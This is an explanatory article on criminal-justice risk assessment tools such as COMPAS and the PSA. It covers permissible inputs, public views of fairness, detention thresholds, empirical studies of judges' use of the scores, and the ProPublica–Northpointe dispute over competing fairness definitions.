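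Starr also contends that developers could drop the legally doubtful inputs because those inputs add little predictive power. The PCRA results complicate this claim. Adding sex might hardly change how well a tool ranks offenders overall, but a woman with a moderate score has good reason to care whether the court thinks her risk is 37% or 52%.

Courts and legislatures have not settled whether a system may use sex or age. Wisconsin's supreme court accepted COMPAS's use of sex in *State v. Loomis* (2016) because it makes the tool more accurate. A New Jersey statute prohibits recommendations on pretrial release from discriminating by gender, which Nguyen and colleagues read as a clear rule against using it. The statute seems less clear than that, since a tool that overstates women's risk by ignoring sex might also discriminate by gender. Nguyen and colleagues also see conflict over age in New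 York, where a statute requires assessments of sex offenders to include age and the judge in *Flores* let an expert inspect the data behind COMPAS. However, the judge's decision to allow the inspection was not a ruling that age is an improper input.

Poverty and family background are harder to place in the three levels. Starr argues that Supreme Court decisions protecting poor defendants should rule out extra punishment for poverty. Starr also compares having a parent with a criminal record to being born outside marriage, because a person can't control or change either and both carry a stigma. On that view, courts should apply intermediate scrutiny to family background, though they have not yet done so.

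### Which traits count when comparing two people?

Nguyen and colleagues argue that a trait such as age, sex or race raises three questions. The first is whether a tool may use the trait as an input, and the second is whether results must be equal across groups defined by it. The third concerns individual fairness, the principle that similar people should get similar results. To apply it, someone must decide whether two defendants with the same record still count as similar if they differ in the trait. The legal review found a constitutional basis for individual fairness but no statute or regulation on risk scores that puts it into practice.

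A companion paper, *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation* (Nguyen, Lazar and colleagues, 2025), tested the third question on 234 people in the US. Each participant saw 14 pairs of real defendants from Maryland with similar criminal histories. An algorithm had labelled one person in each pair low risk and the other high risk, and participants said whether the difference was fair. One group saw only the defendants' criminal history, while the other groups also saw their race, sex or age.

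If learning a trait made people more willing to accept opposite labels, the researchers would take this as evidence against counting that trait in comparisons. The share of "fair" answers was 54.0% with criminal history alone, 54.2% with sex, 55.9% with race and 58.5% with age. None of the differences was statistically significant.

The paper nevertheless concludes that comparisons should count age and sex but ignore race. The experiment found no significant effect for any of the three traits, so it cannot support that distinction, and the conclusion rests on legal and policy arguments instead. Courts scrutinise age and sex less strictly than race, and violence is more common among young people and men. Any link between race and violence may result from historical discrimination. Almost everyone would call the tool unfair if it gave opposite scores to two defendants who differed only in race,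 but if the comparison counted race, they might be classed as too different to raise an alarm.

### What people consider fair

Nguyen and colleagues also asked their participants which facts a tool should use. Of these participants, 91.5% supported using criminal history, 35.5% age, 17.5% sex and 6.0% race. Most participants therefore rejected age and sex as inputs, although the paper proposes counting both when comparing defendants.

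The most detailed survey covers facts that no discrimination law protects. Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, surveyed 576 Americans about ten kinds of information in the COMPAS questionnaire. These are the answers of the 196 participants recruited through Mechanical Turk:

| Information used for a bail decision | Share who called it fair |
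|---|---|
| Current charges | 95% |
| Own criminal history | 94% |
| Substance abuse | 68% |
| Stability of employment and housing | 62% |
| Personality | 46% |
| Attitudes to crime | 40% |
| Safety of neighbourhood | 30% |
| Criminal history of family and friends | 26% |
| Social life and free time | 23% |
| Education and behaviour at school | 21% |

The other 380 participants, who were more representative of the US population, ranked the items similarly but agreed with each other less.

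In a pilot survey, participants explained their answers by choosing from eight reasons. They cited relevance in 74% of answers, far more often than any reason related to discrimination. In the main survey, they rated each kind of information on all eight properties, such as whether it is private, whether a person can choose it and whether it contributes to reoffending. A single statistical model predicted their fairness judgments from these ratings with 88% accuracy. The researchers conclude that people reason in similar ways about fairness but disagree about the facts, especially about cause and effect. If so, better evidence could settle some disputes. But people may first decide they dislike a question and then rate it as irrelevant, in which case evidence would change fewer minds.

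*Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness* (Grgić-Hlača, Weller and colleagues, 2020) asked 329 Americans to rate the fairness of using each of eight inputs from 1 to 7. Participants considered prior offences and the current charge largely fair to use, juvenile records less so, and age, gender and race unfair. Very conservative participants rated the inputs about one point higher on average than very liberal ones, but both groups ranked them in nearly the same order. People who had attended a bail hearing rated the use of juvenile records 0.7 to 0.8 points lower than others. They made up only 15% of the sample, and the study can't show that the experience changed their views.

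In *Evidence-based sentencing*, Scurich and Monahan (2016) asked more than 600 people, weighted to represent the US population, whether they would support shorter sentences for older, female or white offenders, all else being equal. More than three-quarters were open to using age and almost half to using gender, while more than three-quarters opposed using race. Support for using age was much higher than in the later experiment, where 35.5% accepted it, and the wording may explain part of the difference. A shorter sentence for an old man sounds merciful, while an algorithm that counts age may seem to penalize people for being young, even if the two policies have the same effect.

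### What the record leaves out

Suppose Daniel missed his court date last year because he was in hospital. He has since moved in with an aunt who will drive him to every hearing, and he is plainly sorry about the shoplifting. His PSA score doesn't take into account the reason he missed court, his aunt's help or his remorse, but a judge can ask about all three.

The usual defence of leaving such facts out is that a judge who can notice more can also be misled by more. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi divide what influences a judge's forecast into three parts: recorded facts, such as age and charges, which a tool also has; informative facts missing from the data, such as remorse or a gang tattoo; and noise, such as the judge's fatigue or a defendant's manner in court, which tells the judge little or nothing about future conduct. A tool misses the useful unrecorded facts but also avoids the noise, and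 it gives the same score to everyone with the same record.

This is a good trade only if the noise would have hurt more than the lost information would have helped. The two are hard to separate in practice because judges have to infer remorse largely from a defendant's manner, and they may mistake nervousness for indifference or a practised lie for remorse. The argument for this trade is also stronger for the score than for the final decision, because the judge still sees the defendant, and tiredness and first impressions can affect whether the judge follows the score.

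Some of these omissions also reflect choices about record-keeping. Court staff could note why a person missed a hearing, and developers could then test whether people who were in hospital are more likely to miss the next one. Remorse would be harder to add, because defendants who knew it would lower their scores would all have a reason to appear sorry.

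## Which errors and which aims of punishment come first?

Suppose a county has chosen its target and inputs, and its tool estimates that a defendant has a 30% chance of committing a violent crime before trial. The judge still has to decide whether 30% is high enough to justify jail. That depends on how bad it is to jail someone harmless compared with releasing someone dangerous.

### The threshold rule

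Decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, turns a view about these two mistakes into a threshold. Let p be the probability that the defendant will do harm if released. Let C_FP measure how bad it is to jail someone who would have done no harm (a false positive), and C_FN how bad it is to release someone who then does harm (a false negative).

If the judge detains the defendant, the decision is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. If the judge releases the defendant, the decision is a mistake with probability p, and its expected cost is p × C_FN. Detention has the lower expected cost when

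p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP

Adding p × C_FP to both sides gives p × (C_FP + C_FN) > C_FP. The judge should therefore detain when

**p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)**

Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so nobody has to put a price on either.

| A false positive is... | Calculation | Detain above |
|---|---|---|
| ten times as bad as a false negative | 10 / (10 + 1) | 91% |
| equally bad | 1 / (1 + 1) | 50% |
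| a quarter as bad | 1 / (1 + 4) | 20% |

The defendant with a 30% risk goes to jail under the last view and goes home under the other two. Judges can agree on all the facts and still disagree about the decision. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi interpret some ideological differences between judges as differences in which error they try harder to avoid, false negatives for strict judges and false positives for lenient ones.

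The rule ignores how bad jail is for a person who would have done harm. If jail is equally bad for everyone, detention does a fixed amount of harm, C_J, and the judge should detain only when p > C_J / C_FN. This raises the threshold from 20% to 25% if jail is a quarter as bad as the crime, and from 50% to 100% if the two are equally bad. In the second case, detention can at best prevent as much harm as it causes.

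The rule also assumes that the court's response prevents the harm. In *Triage Score*, Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) object that a risk score estimates only what will happen if the court does not intervene. They sort defendants into four groups according to what cash bail would do. Some would be rearrested with or without it, and some would not be rearrested either way. Bail would prevent a third group from committing a crime and lead a fourth group to commit one. Two defendants can have the same high score even if bail would prevent a crime by only one of them. Imai and colleagues propose scores that compare outcomes under each possible decision, though they have not built one for courts to use.

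### Does Blackstone's ratio apply to detention?

The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the 1760s that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Many people take this ratio to mean that a jury should convict only if it is at least 91% sure.

However, treating a wrongful conviction as several times worse than a wrongful acquittal does not guarantee that wrongful acquittals will outnumber wrongful convictions by the same ratio. Suppose juries hear 1,000 cases, each with a 95% probability of guilt. If the threshold for conviction is lower than that, they convict everyone, including about 50 innocent people. All the errors are then wrongful convictions, even though the threshold was meant to protect the innocent.

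The ratio is an even less certain guide to detention before trial. A trial concerns a past event, and evidence such as a video recording can make a jury almost certain. Forecasts of serious crime never come close to a 91% probability, so applying Blackstone's threshold would end preventive detention.

The errors also differ in the harm they cause. A mistaken acquittal lets someone escape punishment for a past crime, while a mistaken release can lead to a new victim. An unnecessary week in jail is also less harmful than an unjust ten-year sentence. Both differences favour a lower threshold for detention. However, the guilty people in Blackstone's comparison deserve punishment, whereas a detained defendant has not committed the predicted crime and is legally innocent of the current charge. Even a correct detention therefore harms someone who may not deserve it, which is a reason to use the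 stricter formula with C_J.

American law permits preventive detention without setting a numerical threshold. In *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*, Stevenson and Mayson interpret the Supreme Court's decisions as a cost-benefit test in which detention must prevent more harm than it causes. They argue that the detainee's suffering must count in full because the state may not punish people before conviction. Their survey asked participants to imagine being both the detainee and the crime victim, for example by choosing between a month in jail and being burgled. The median participant considered one day in jail as bad as a burglary, three days as bad as a robbery, and a month as bad as an aggravated assault. Answers were similar across race, gender and class, and among people who had experienced jail or crime.

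On these values, a court could justify detaining people with a 50% chance of committing a serious assault within two weeks, according to the researchers' article for The Appeal, *Virtually No One is Dangerous Enough to Justify Jail*. Detaining two such people for two weeks each would prevent one assault, on average, for a total of one month in jail. No existing tool can identify such people. In one study of COMPAS, the highest-risk group had a 2.5% chance of arrest for a violent offense within a month, so a court would have to jail 40 of them for a month to prevent one such arrest. Arrests miss much violence, but even if the true rate were five times as high, the court would still have to jail eight people for a month to prevent one violent offense.

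Stevenson and Mayson conclude that detention to prevent crime almost never passes the test. Their survey leaves out indirect harms, such as fear in the neighbourhood and the expense of running jails, though they expect these to arise on both sides. A harder objection is that an arrested person may have a weaker claim to concern than the person he or she has threatened. Stevenson and Mayson accept that this intuition is powerful in some cases but find it hard to reconcile with the presumption of innocence.

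A detention policy implies a judgment about how much worse a crime is than an unnecessary detention, even if nobody states the ratio. Moore, Ferguson and Guerin (2023), in *How accurate are rebuttable presumptions of pretrial dangerousness?*, followed more than 15,000 released felony defendants in Bernalillo County, New Mexico. Of those with the highest PSA score and a violence flag, 7% faced a new violent felony charge before trial, and 71% faced no new charge of any kind. Under the basic threshold rule, detaining this whole group to prevent violent felonies makes sense only if one such felony is at least 13 times as bad as an unnecessary detention (93 ÷ 7). Many people would accept that ratio for murder, but fewer would accept it for a punch that breaks someone's nose.

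A spokesperson for the state's governor responded that the study included nearly 100 defendants charged with new violent felonies, and therefore nearly 100 victims. The spokesperson was right to point to the harm from false negatives, but left out the people whom a stricter policy would have jailed needlessly. Moore and colleagues point out that the public rarely hears about those people, whereas a released defendant who commits a terrible crime makes the news. Officials who respond to the resulting pressure will set a lower threshold for detention than their own view of the two harms would justify.

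### Who writes the table of responses?

Courts seldom write down a ratio for how much worse one kind of error is than another. Instead, they use a table of responses, which for the PSA is the local Release Conditions Matrix. The *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix*, from Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research (APPR), recommends that the policy team writing the matrix include judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers, police, jail staff, pretrial officers, court administrators and victim services.

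The team chooses a level of supervision for each combination of the two main scores, then decides what each level involves. It can also add guidance for particular charges, because a person accused of a serious violent crime may have no record and so a low score. When a county first adopts the PSA, the team does not know how often local people with each score miss court or are arrested. APPR suggests starting with figures from the places where researchers developed the tool and revising the table later.

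Daniel, the invented shoplifter, scored 4 for missed court dates and 5 for new arrests, with no violence flag. The City of New Orleans' *New Orleans Public Safety Assessment Model* puts that combination at level 4 of 5 and recommends release with intensive supervision, which means two meetings and two phone calls a month. If he had scored 6 for new arrests, or had a violence flag, he would have been at level 5, for which it recommends a detention hearing.

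Arizona's table, in the Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *PSA Decision Making Framework* (2015), uses the sum of the two scores. Daniel's total of 9 falls in the top band, so the recommendation is maximum conditions if a judge releases him. Under Arizona's rules, the same recommendation applies to anyone charged with murder, robbery or certain other crimes, whatever their scores. A charge of stalking or domestic violence moves a defendant up one level. These charge-based rules reflect a judgment, made outside the statistical model, about which false negatives are worst.

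APPR's *Promoting Success* advises that a table should never include detention, because state law determines who is eligible for detention and a judge must hold a hearing first. New Orleans's table includes a detention hearing anyway, and Moore and colleagues report that New Jersey and San Francisco use the PSA to recommend detention.

*Promoting Success* also calls for community members to help shape the table. But Koepke and Robinson argue in *Danger Ahead* that these tables "embody crucial moral judgments, yet currently escape public scrutiny". The Arizona example supports their argument. The foundation marked it confidential and for authorised sites only, although it is now on the state courts' website.

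### One algorithm, two policies

Better prediction can reduce both kinds of error, but someone must still decide how to use the improvement. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, trained a machine-learning model on past bail cases and simulated what would have happened if it had decided whom to jail. To deal with the selective labels problem, they used the near-random assignment of cases to stricter and more lenient judges. In the simulation, one policy reduced crime by up to 24.7% without changing the jailing rate, and another reduced jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, "crime" here mainly meant missing a court date, so robberies did not necessarily fall by a quarter, though every category of crime fell.

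These gains were possible because judges ranked defendants poorly. They released people with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as people with a risk of 48%. Stricter judges jailed extra people from every risk level, rather than just the next most dangerous defendants.

Imagine a court that sees 1,000 defendants, jails 300, and has 100 crimes committed by the people it releases. Applying the two maximum reductions gives:

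| Policy | People jailed | Crimes by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Judges' decisions | 300 | 100 |
| Algorithm, same jailing | 300 | 75 |
| Algorithm, same crime | 174 | 100 |

Both algorithmic policies improve on the judges' results. The policy that keeps jailing constant prevents 25 more crimes than the policy in the last row and jails 126 more people, or about five for each additional crime prevented. Someone who considers one missed hearing less bad than five detentions should prefer to jail fewer people. Someone thinking of violent crime might prefer to jail more. The predictions are identical under both policies, so the choice between them is moral. The court could also choose a policy in between.

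The comparison with judges depends on what judges are trying to achieve. In a later analysis, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise, Rambachan used the same data with weaker assumptions about judges' aims and estimated that at least 20% of judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Using an algorithm only where judges made such mistakes improved decisions, but replacing judges in every decision gave ambiguous results that depended on which outcomes the policymaker valued.

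### What is a sentence for?

Bail decisions have only a few lawful purposes, mainly getting defendants to court and protecting the public. A criminal sentence can have at least four, and a risk score helps with some more than others.

| Aim | What the judge needs to know | What a forecast of rearrest adds |
|---|---|---|
| Desert, or retribution: punish in proportion to blame | How serious the crime was and how much the offender is to blame | Nothing |
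| Deterrence: discourage crime by the offender and others | How people respond to the threat of punishment | Very little |
| Incapacitation: prevent crime by confining the offender | What the offender would do if free | An estimate of exactly this |
| Rehabilitation: help the offender to stop committing crimes | Which treatment would work | Who may need help, but not what kind |

Suppose two men with similar records burgle a house together, one aged 20 and the other 45. Youth reduces blame but raises the risk of reoffending, so desert supports an equal or shorter sentence for the younger man, while incapacitation supports a longer one.

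Eaglin and another legal scholar, Erin Collins, argue that risk scores favour incapacitation. A score gives the judge a number for that aim but no comparable number for the other three, so incapacitation may get more weight than the judge or legislature intended.

Defenders of the scores can reply that judges weigh the other aims themselves. A score does not prevent a judge from giving the two burglars equal sentences. This reply works better when the score is only one document in the file. If sentencing guidelines attach a recommended sentence to the score, the judge has to depart from that sentence to give desert its usual weight.

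Another option is to rank the aims openly. Slobogin (2024) proposes that desert should set a range for the sentence and risk should determine the release date within it. If the range for burglary were two to four years, a burglar would leave prison after two years unless a statistical tool found a high risk of violent crime. The range limits how much a forecast can add to a sentence. It would not satisfy anyone who believes equally guilty people must serve equal time, because one of two equally guilty burglars could still serve twice as long as the other.

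### What judges in Virginia did with the scores

Virginia added risk scores to its sentencing guidelines in the early 2000s to keep low-risk nonviolent offenders out of prison and jail, and to allow longer sentences for high-risk sex offenders. Judges kept the final decision. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) uses several methods to study what changed.

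They began by comparing people just above and just below the cut-offs, who were nearly identical except for the recommendation. Nonviolent offenders who barely qualified for an alternative to prison or jail were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up than those who barely missed it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Sex offenders just above their cut-off were 6 percentage points more likely to be locked up than those just below it, and their sentences were 34% longer. The scores clearly influenced judges, but fewer than half of the nonviolent offenders recommended for an alternative received one.

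Next, Stevenson and Doleac compared changes over time for offenders who were eligible for scoring and offenders who were not. For nonviolent offenders, the overall use of prison and jail did not change. Judges appear to have moved time behind bars from low-risk to high-risk people. The study found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, as it should have if the scores had improved judges' forecasts. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over the years.

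Part of the explanation is that judges were often lenient to young defendants despite their high scores, which depended heavily on age. Relative to older defendants, young defendants became 4 percentage points more likely to go to prison or jail after Virginia adopted the tool, and their sentences became 12% longer. In a simulation in which judges followed every recommendation, the increases were 15 points and 53%. The judges' continued leniency supports the reply to Collins and Eaglin, but only partly, because young defendants still did worse than before.

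Weak prediction is a more plausible explanation than harm done by prison. Even under ideal conditions, forecasts explained less than 3% of the variation in reoffending. Prison might have made high-risk people more likely to offend, which would have cancelled out the benefit of confining them, but the researchers found that incarceration reduced reoffending for up to seven years after sentencing.

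Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the tool changed racial disparities across the state, though they could not rule out a moderate increase in sentence lengths for black defendants. But disparities grew in the courts that responded most to the scores. Black defendants had higher scores on average, and judges were more likely to show leniency to high-scoring white defendants than to black defendants with the same score.

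Overall incarceration of sex offenders fell, the opposite of what the state intended, even though the guidelines allowed only increases in their sentences. One possible reason is that a low score gave judges political cover, because they could blame the tool if someone they released reoffended. The economist Alex Albright makes the related point in the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides?* that algorithms can affect decisions through the recommendations attached to them as well as through their predictions.

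The published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024), also found no detectable gains in public safety or reductions in incarceration, and judges' departures from the recommendations suggested that the judges had other aims. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that in the study's simulation, strict compliance with the recommendations would have reduced incarceration and shortened sentences but slightly increased reoffending. The simulation assumes that people in prison would have reoffended as often as released people with the same score, an assumption that the selective labels problem makes doubtful.

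### Randomised trials of the PSA

In a before-and-after comparison, other changes can look like effects of a tool. A randomised trial avoids this problem. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes one in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a court employee numbered cases as they arrived, and the numbers determined, essentially at random, whether the judge received the PSA. The judge then chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which releases a person without any payment.

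*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 first arrests from this trial. It counted cash bail as a false positive if the person would have caused no trouble on a signature bond. Nobody can observe that directly, but randomisation makes it possible to calculate the difference in false positives between the two groups. Suppose each group contains the same unknown number of people who would cause no trouble. If the judge gives 420 of them signature bonds with the PSA and 400 without it, the judge has imposed 20 fewer unnecessary bails with the PSA, whatever the total.

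Giving the judge the PSA made no statistically significant difference to false positives, false negatives or the overall error rate. The judge's decisions matched the PSA's recommendation in about 70% of cases when the judge had not seen it and about 76% when the judge had.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated that following every PSA recommendation would have led the court to impose unnecessary cash bail (a false positive) more often, especially on non-white people, without clearly reducing false negatives. They then varied how bad a false positive was assumed to be relative to a false negative. For violent crime, the judge's own decisions were better if a false positive was at least 0.35 times as bad as a false negative. For missed court dates, they were better if it was at least 1.63 times as bad. The evidence did not favour following the PSA alone at any ratio between 0.01 and 100.

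This does not prove that the scores are poor, because the recommendations came from Dane County's table of responses, and a more lenient table would have produced fewer false positives from the same scores. The data were also interim, covering about 40% of the trial's cases, and came from a single county.

A second trial suggests how much local practice matters. Imai and colleagues describe 9,855 cases from four Utah counties, where judges made the first bail decision from paper files without a hearing. When these judges disagreed with the PSA's recommendations, they were usually harsher, the reverse of the pattern in Dane County. In 52.7% of cases without the PSA, they required cash bail although the PSA would have recommended release. With the PSA, the figure was 46.1%. The two states use the same scoring rules but have different tables and judges.

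### Why judges override the recommendations

Some judges pay little attention to the scores. In interviews for *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022), judges looked first at the type of charge and the violence flag. One reported having "pretty much disregarded the risk scores" in favour of the underlying facts. Another deferred to the recommendation when scores were very high or very low.

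Overrides can improve decisions or make them worse. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi discuss a study by Angelova and co-authors of 62 bail judges, some of whom did better than the algorithm. Those judges were less likely to release people who were accused of violence against an adult or whose cases had aggravating circumstances. The judges who did worse were more likely to jail people with out-of-state addresses, although such an address was not a strong predictor of misconduct.

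In a 2026 review, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. They cite an analysis of 22 observational studies in which the odds of incarceration were 37% lower with risk assessment and the odds of reoffending were 15% lower. More than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias, and the first randomised trial found no improvement. There is little sign so far that judges follow the tools blindly.

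Slobogin (2023), in *Presumptive Use of Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments*, proposes giving judges less freedom to override well-validated tools, so that the tools' results would usually dictate pretrial outcomes. Slobogin argues that the tools are more likely to be accurate than judges and would reduce detention. The simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues supports that expectation for a machine-learning model, but the Dane County trial does not support it for the PSA. Binding judges to a tool would also bind them to the cost ratio in its table of responses. The county would have to settle in advance what judges now decide case by case, such as how much mercy to show a 19-year-old with a high score.

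## What was the dispute over fairness in the COMPAS risk score?

A threshold determines how a court trades one kind of error against the other, but not which groups bear the errors. Who bears them became a public dispute on 23 May 2016, when ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, an investigation of COMPAS in Broward County, Florida. The article began with two arrests for petty theft. Brisha Borden, who is black, was 18 and had briefly taken a child's bicycle and scooter. Her record consisted of juvenile misdemeanours. Vernon Prater, who is white, was 41 and had shoplifted tools worth $86. He had already served five years in prison for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery. COMPAS gave Borden a score of 8 out of 10 and Prater a 3. Two years later, Borden had no new charges and Prater was in prison for breaking into a warehouse.

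Two cases can't show a pattern, so the reporters also collected data on thousands of people.

### What ProPublica measured

ProPublica's reporters used Florida's open-records law to obtain the scores of all 18,610 people Broward County assessed in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 assessed before trial because the county mainly used COMPAS to decide on pretrial release. Their article *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how they then matched names and birth dates to court records up to 1 April 2016. In a random sample of 400 cases, just under 4% of the matches were wrong. The reporters counted a person as reoffending if police arrested that person again within two years, not counting traffic tickets or arrests for missed hearings.

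After further exclusions, the comparison of errors covered 7,214 people. ProPublica treated medium and high scores (5 to 10) as "higher risk" and low scores (1 to 4) as "lower risk".

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher risk, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |
| Higher risk, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| Lower risk, new arrest | 532 | 461 |
| Lower risk, no new arrest | 990 | 1,139 |
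| **Total** | **3,696** | **2,454** |

Of the 1,795 black defendants with no new arrest, 805 had a higher-risk label, a false positive rate of 44.8%. For white defendants the rate was 23.5% (349 of 1,488). The false negative rates were 28.0% for black defendants (532 of 1,901) and 47.7% for white defendants (461 of 966). Mistakes therefore tended to overstate black defendants' risk and understate white defendants' risk. The separate COMPAS score for violent crime had a similar gap in false positive rates, at 38% for black defendants and 18% for white defendants.

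ProPublica also used a statistical model to compare defendants of the same age and sex with similar criminal histories and the same outcome over the next two years. Black defendants were still 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher-risk label.

### Northpointe's reply

Northpointe, the maker of COMPAS, responded in July 2016 with a 37-page critique. It argued mainly that a fair comparison starts with people who have the same label. In ProPublica's table, 63.0% of black defendants labelled higher risk had a new arrest (1,369 of 2,174), compared with 59.1% of white defendants (505 of 854). Overall accuracy was also similar, with correct labels for 63.8% of black defendants and 67.0% of white defendants. In equivant's *Response to ProPublica*, the company blamed statistical mistakes for what it called "a false conclusion of racial bias".

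Northpointe did not deny that the error rates differed, but called the gap "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" for groups with different distributions of scores. It considered such rates of no practical use to officials. A judge knows the score but not what the defendant will do, so a rate calculated only among people who do not reoffend does not help the judge decide how far to trust the label. Berk, Heidari and colleagues (2017), in *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments*, use the term "conditional use error" for the share of predictions that turn out wrong, because officials use the prediction when they decide.

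Independent researchers reached similar results. In September 2016, *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, by Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, reanalysed ProPublica's data on 5,278 black and white defendants. It applied a standard from educational and psychological testing, under which a given score should predict the same result in every group.

| COMPAS category | Black defendants with a new arrest | White defendants with a new arrest |
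|---|---|---|
| Low | 35% | 29% |
| Medium | 56% | 53% |
| High | 75% | 73% |

The AUC, which measures how well the score ranks people, was 0.70 for black defendants and 0.69 for white defendants. In *A computer program used for bail and sentencing decisions was labeled biased*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2016) compared black and white defendants who had the same score. Among those who scored 7, for example, 61% of black defendants and 60% of white defendants reoffended.

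Each side's figures can be reproduced from the other side's work. Flores and colleagues found false positive rates of 42% for black defendants and 22% for white defendants in a slightly smaller sample, close to ProPublica's rates. ProPublica had itself published the figures that supported Northpointe, which showed that the higher-risk label was right for 63% of the black defendants who received it and 59% of the white defendants. The two sides divided the same number, the 805 black defendants who were labelled higher risk but had no new arrest, by different totals. ProPublica divided it by the 1,795 black defendants who had no new arrest. Northpointe preferred to divide it by the 2,174 black defendants who were labelled higher risk. By Northpointe's measure, the label was wrong slightly less often for black defendants (37%) than for white defendants (41%).

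ProPublica's wording made the two measures easy to confuse. The original article printed its false positive rates beside the words "Labeled Higher Risk, But Didn't Re-Offend", which a reader could take to mean the share of people labeled higher risk who didn't re-offend. ProPublica made this mistake itself in its July reply, writing that 45% of black higher-risk defendants "were misclassified", when the correct figure for that group is 37%.

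### Five definitions of fairness

Symbols make the definitions easier to compare. Let Y = 1 if the person has a new arrest and Y = 0 if not. Let S be the person's score and G their group, a or b. Let H = 1 if the person is labeled high-risk and H = 0 if labeled low-risk. P(Y = 1 | H = 1) is the probability of a new arrest among people labeled high-risk.

**Calibration** requires each score to correspond to the same chance of arrest in every group. Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, writes it this way, for every score s:

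P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = a) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = b)

**Predictive parity** applies the same idea to the high-risk label:

P(Y = 1 | H = 1, G = a) = P(Y = 1 | H = 1, G = b)

Calibration does not guarantee predictive parity, although Chouldechova treats parity as a consequence of it. Suppose a score of 6 means a 50% chance of arrest in both groups, a score of 9 means an 80% chance, and both scores count as high risk. If 80 of 100 high-risk people in Group A score 9 and the other 20 score 6, the high-risk label is right 74% of the time. If only 20 of 100 in Group B score 9 and the other 80 score 6, the label is right 56% of the time, even though the scores are calibrated in both groups.

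**Error rate balance** starts from what people went on to do. Both error rates must be the same in each group:

P(H = 1 | Y = 0, G = a) = P(H = 1 | Y = 0, G = b)

P(H = 0 | Y = 1, G = a) = P(H = 0 | Y = 1, G = b)

**Equal shares labelled high risk**, often called statistical parity, ignores outcomes altogether:

P(H = 1 | G = a) = P(H = 1 | G = b)

COMPAS fails the test of equal shares in Broward County, where it labeled 59% of black defendants and 35% of white defendants higher-risk. ProPublica did not demand equal shares. In its July reply, it compared these figures with the shares of defendants who were arrested again, which were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. The higher-risk share was therefore above the rearrest rate for black defendants and below it for white defendants.

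**Treating similar individuals alike** is the principle of individual fairness. If X stands for the facts that count when comparing two people, a simple version says that for every combination of facts x:

P(H = 1 | X = x, G = a) = P(H = 1 | X = x, G = b)

Under the fuller principle, people who are nearly the same should also get nearly the same score. Whether COMPAS passes depends on which facts X includes. If X includes every answer on the COMPAS questionnaire, the tool passes automatically, because race is not an input. If X includes only age, sex and criminal history, ProPublica's 45% gap is evidence that it fails. COMPAS also counts facts such as education and employment, which could explain some or all of that gap. Northpointe treats these facts as relevant, but someone who thinks a court should ignore a defendant's education will see their use as unequal treatment.

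| Definition | Question it answers | Whose complaint it expresses |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Does a 7 mean the same risk for everyone? | A judge who would otherwise have to read scores differently by race |
| Predictive parity | Is the high-risk label equally reliable in each group? | A judge or supervising officer who acts on the label |
| Error rate balance | Do people who behave the same way face the same chance of a wrong label? | A defendant wrongly labelled high risk, or the victim of someone wrongly labelled low risk |
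| Equal shares | Does the tool single out one group more often? | Members of the public who see one community bear most of the detention |
| Similar individuals alike | Would someone of another race with the same relevant facts get the same label? | A defendant who compares their treatment with another person's |

The statistician Andrew Gelman told ProPublica that a system like COMPAS might be unbiased from the perspective of the person passing sentence, "but from the perspective of a criminal defendant it could be biased."

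Chouldechova shows that if a court gives a harsher penalty to everyone labelled high risk, the gap in average penalty between two groups of people who do not reoffend equals the extra penalty multiplied by the difference in the groups' false positive rates. If the label added 30 days in jail, then at Broward's rates black defendants who did not reoffend would serve an average of 13.5 extra days, and white defendants who did not reoffend would serve 7. The gap in false positives persisted among people charged with misdemeanours who had similar numbers of prior offences, so differences in criminal record do not fully explain it.

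By the end of 2016, four groups of researchers had shown that an imperfect score cannot be equally predictive and also have equal error rates for groups with different base rates. ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say* reported their work that December. Chouldechova had reinterpreted the Broward scores so that the error rates matched. The higher-risk label was then right for 69% of black defendants, while the figure for white defendants stayed at 59%, so the gap grew from 4 percentage points to 10. Northpointe declined to comment on the research, and Broward officials said they had not changed how they used the scores.

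### Did ProPublica mishandle the data?

Flores and colleagues objected that ProPublica had tested COMPAS on the wrong people. Northpointe had developed the reoffending scales for people on probation or parole, not defendants awaiting trial. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* answered that Broward County used the scores mainly for pretrial decisions. That justifies the sample as a test of what happened in Broward, though some of the fault may lie with the county for using the scales on people they were not designed for.

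Northpointe also objected to combining medium and high scores, which it said inflated the false positive rate. ProPublica cited the company's user guide, which says that supervision agencies are more interested in medium and high scores than in low ones. When Flores and colleagues counted only scores of 8 to 10 as high risk, the false positive rates fell to 14% for black defendants and 5% for white defendants. Northpointe was therefore right that combining the categories raised the rates, but the stricter cut-off increased the ratio between the groups.

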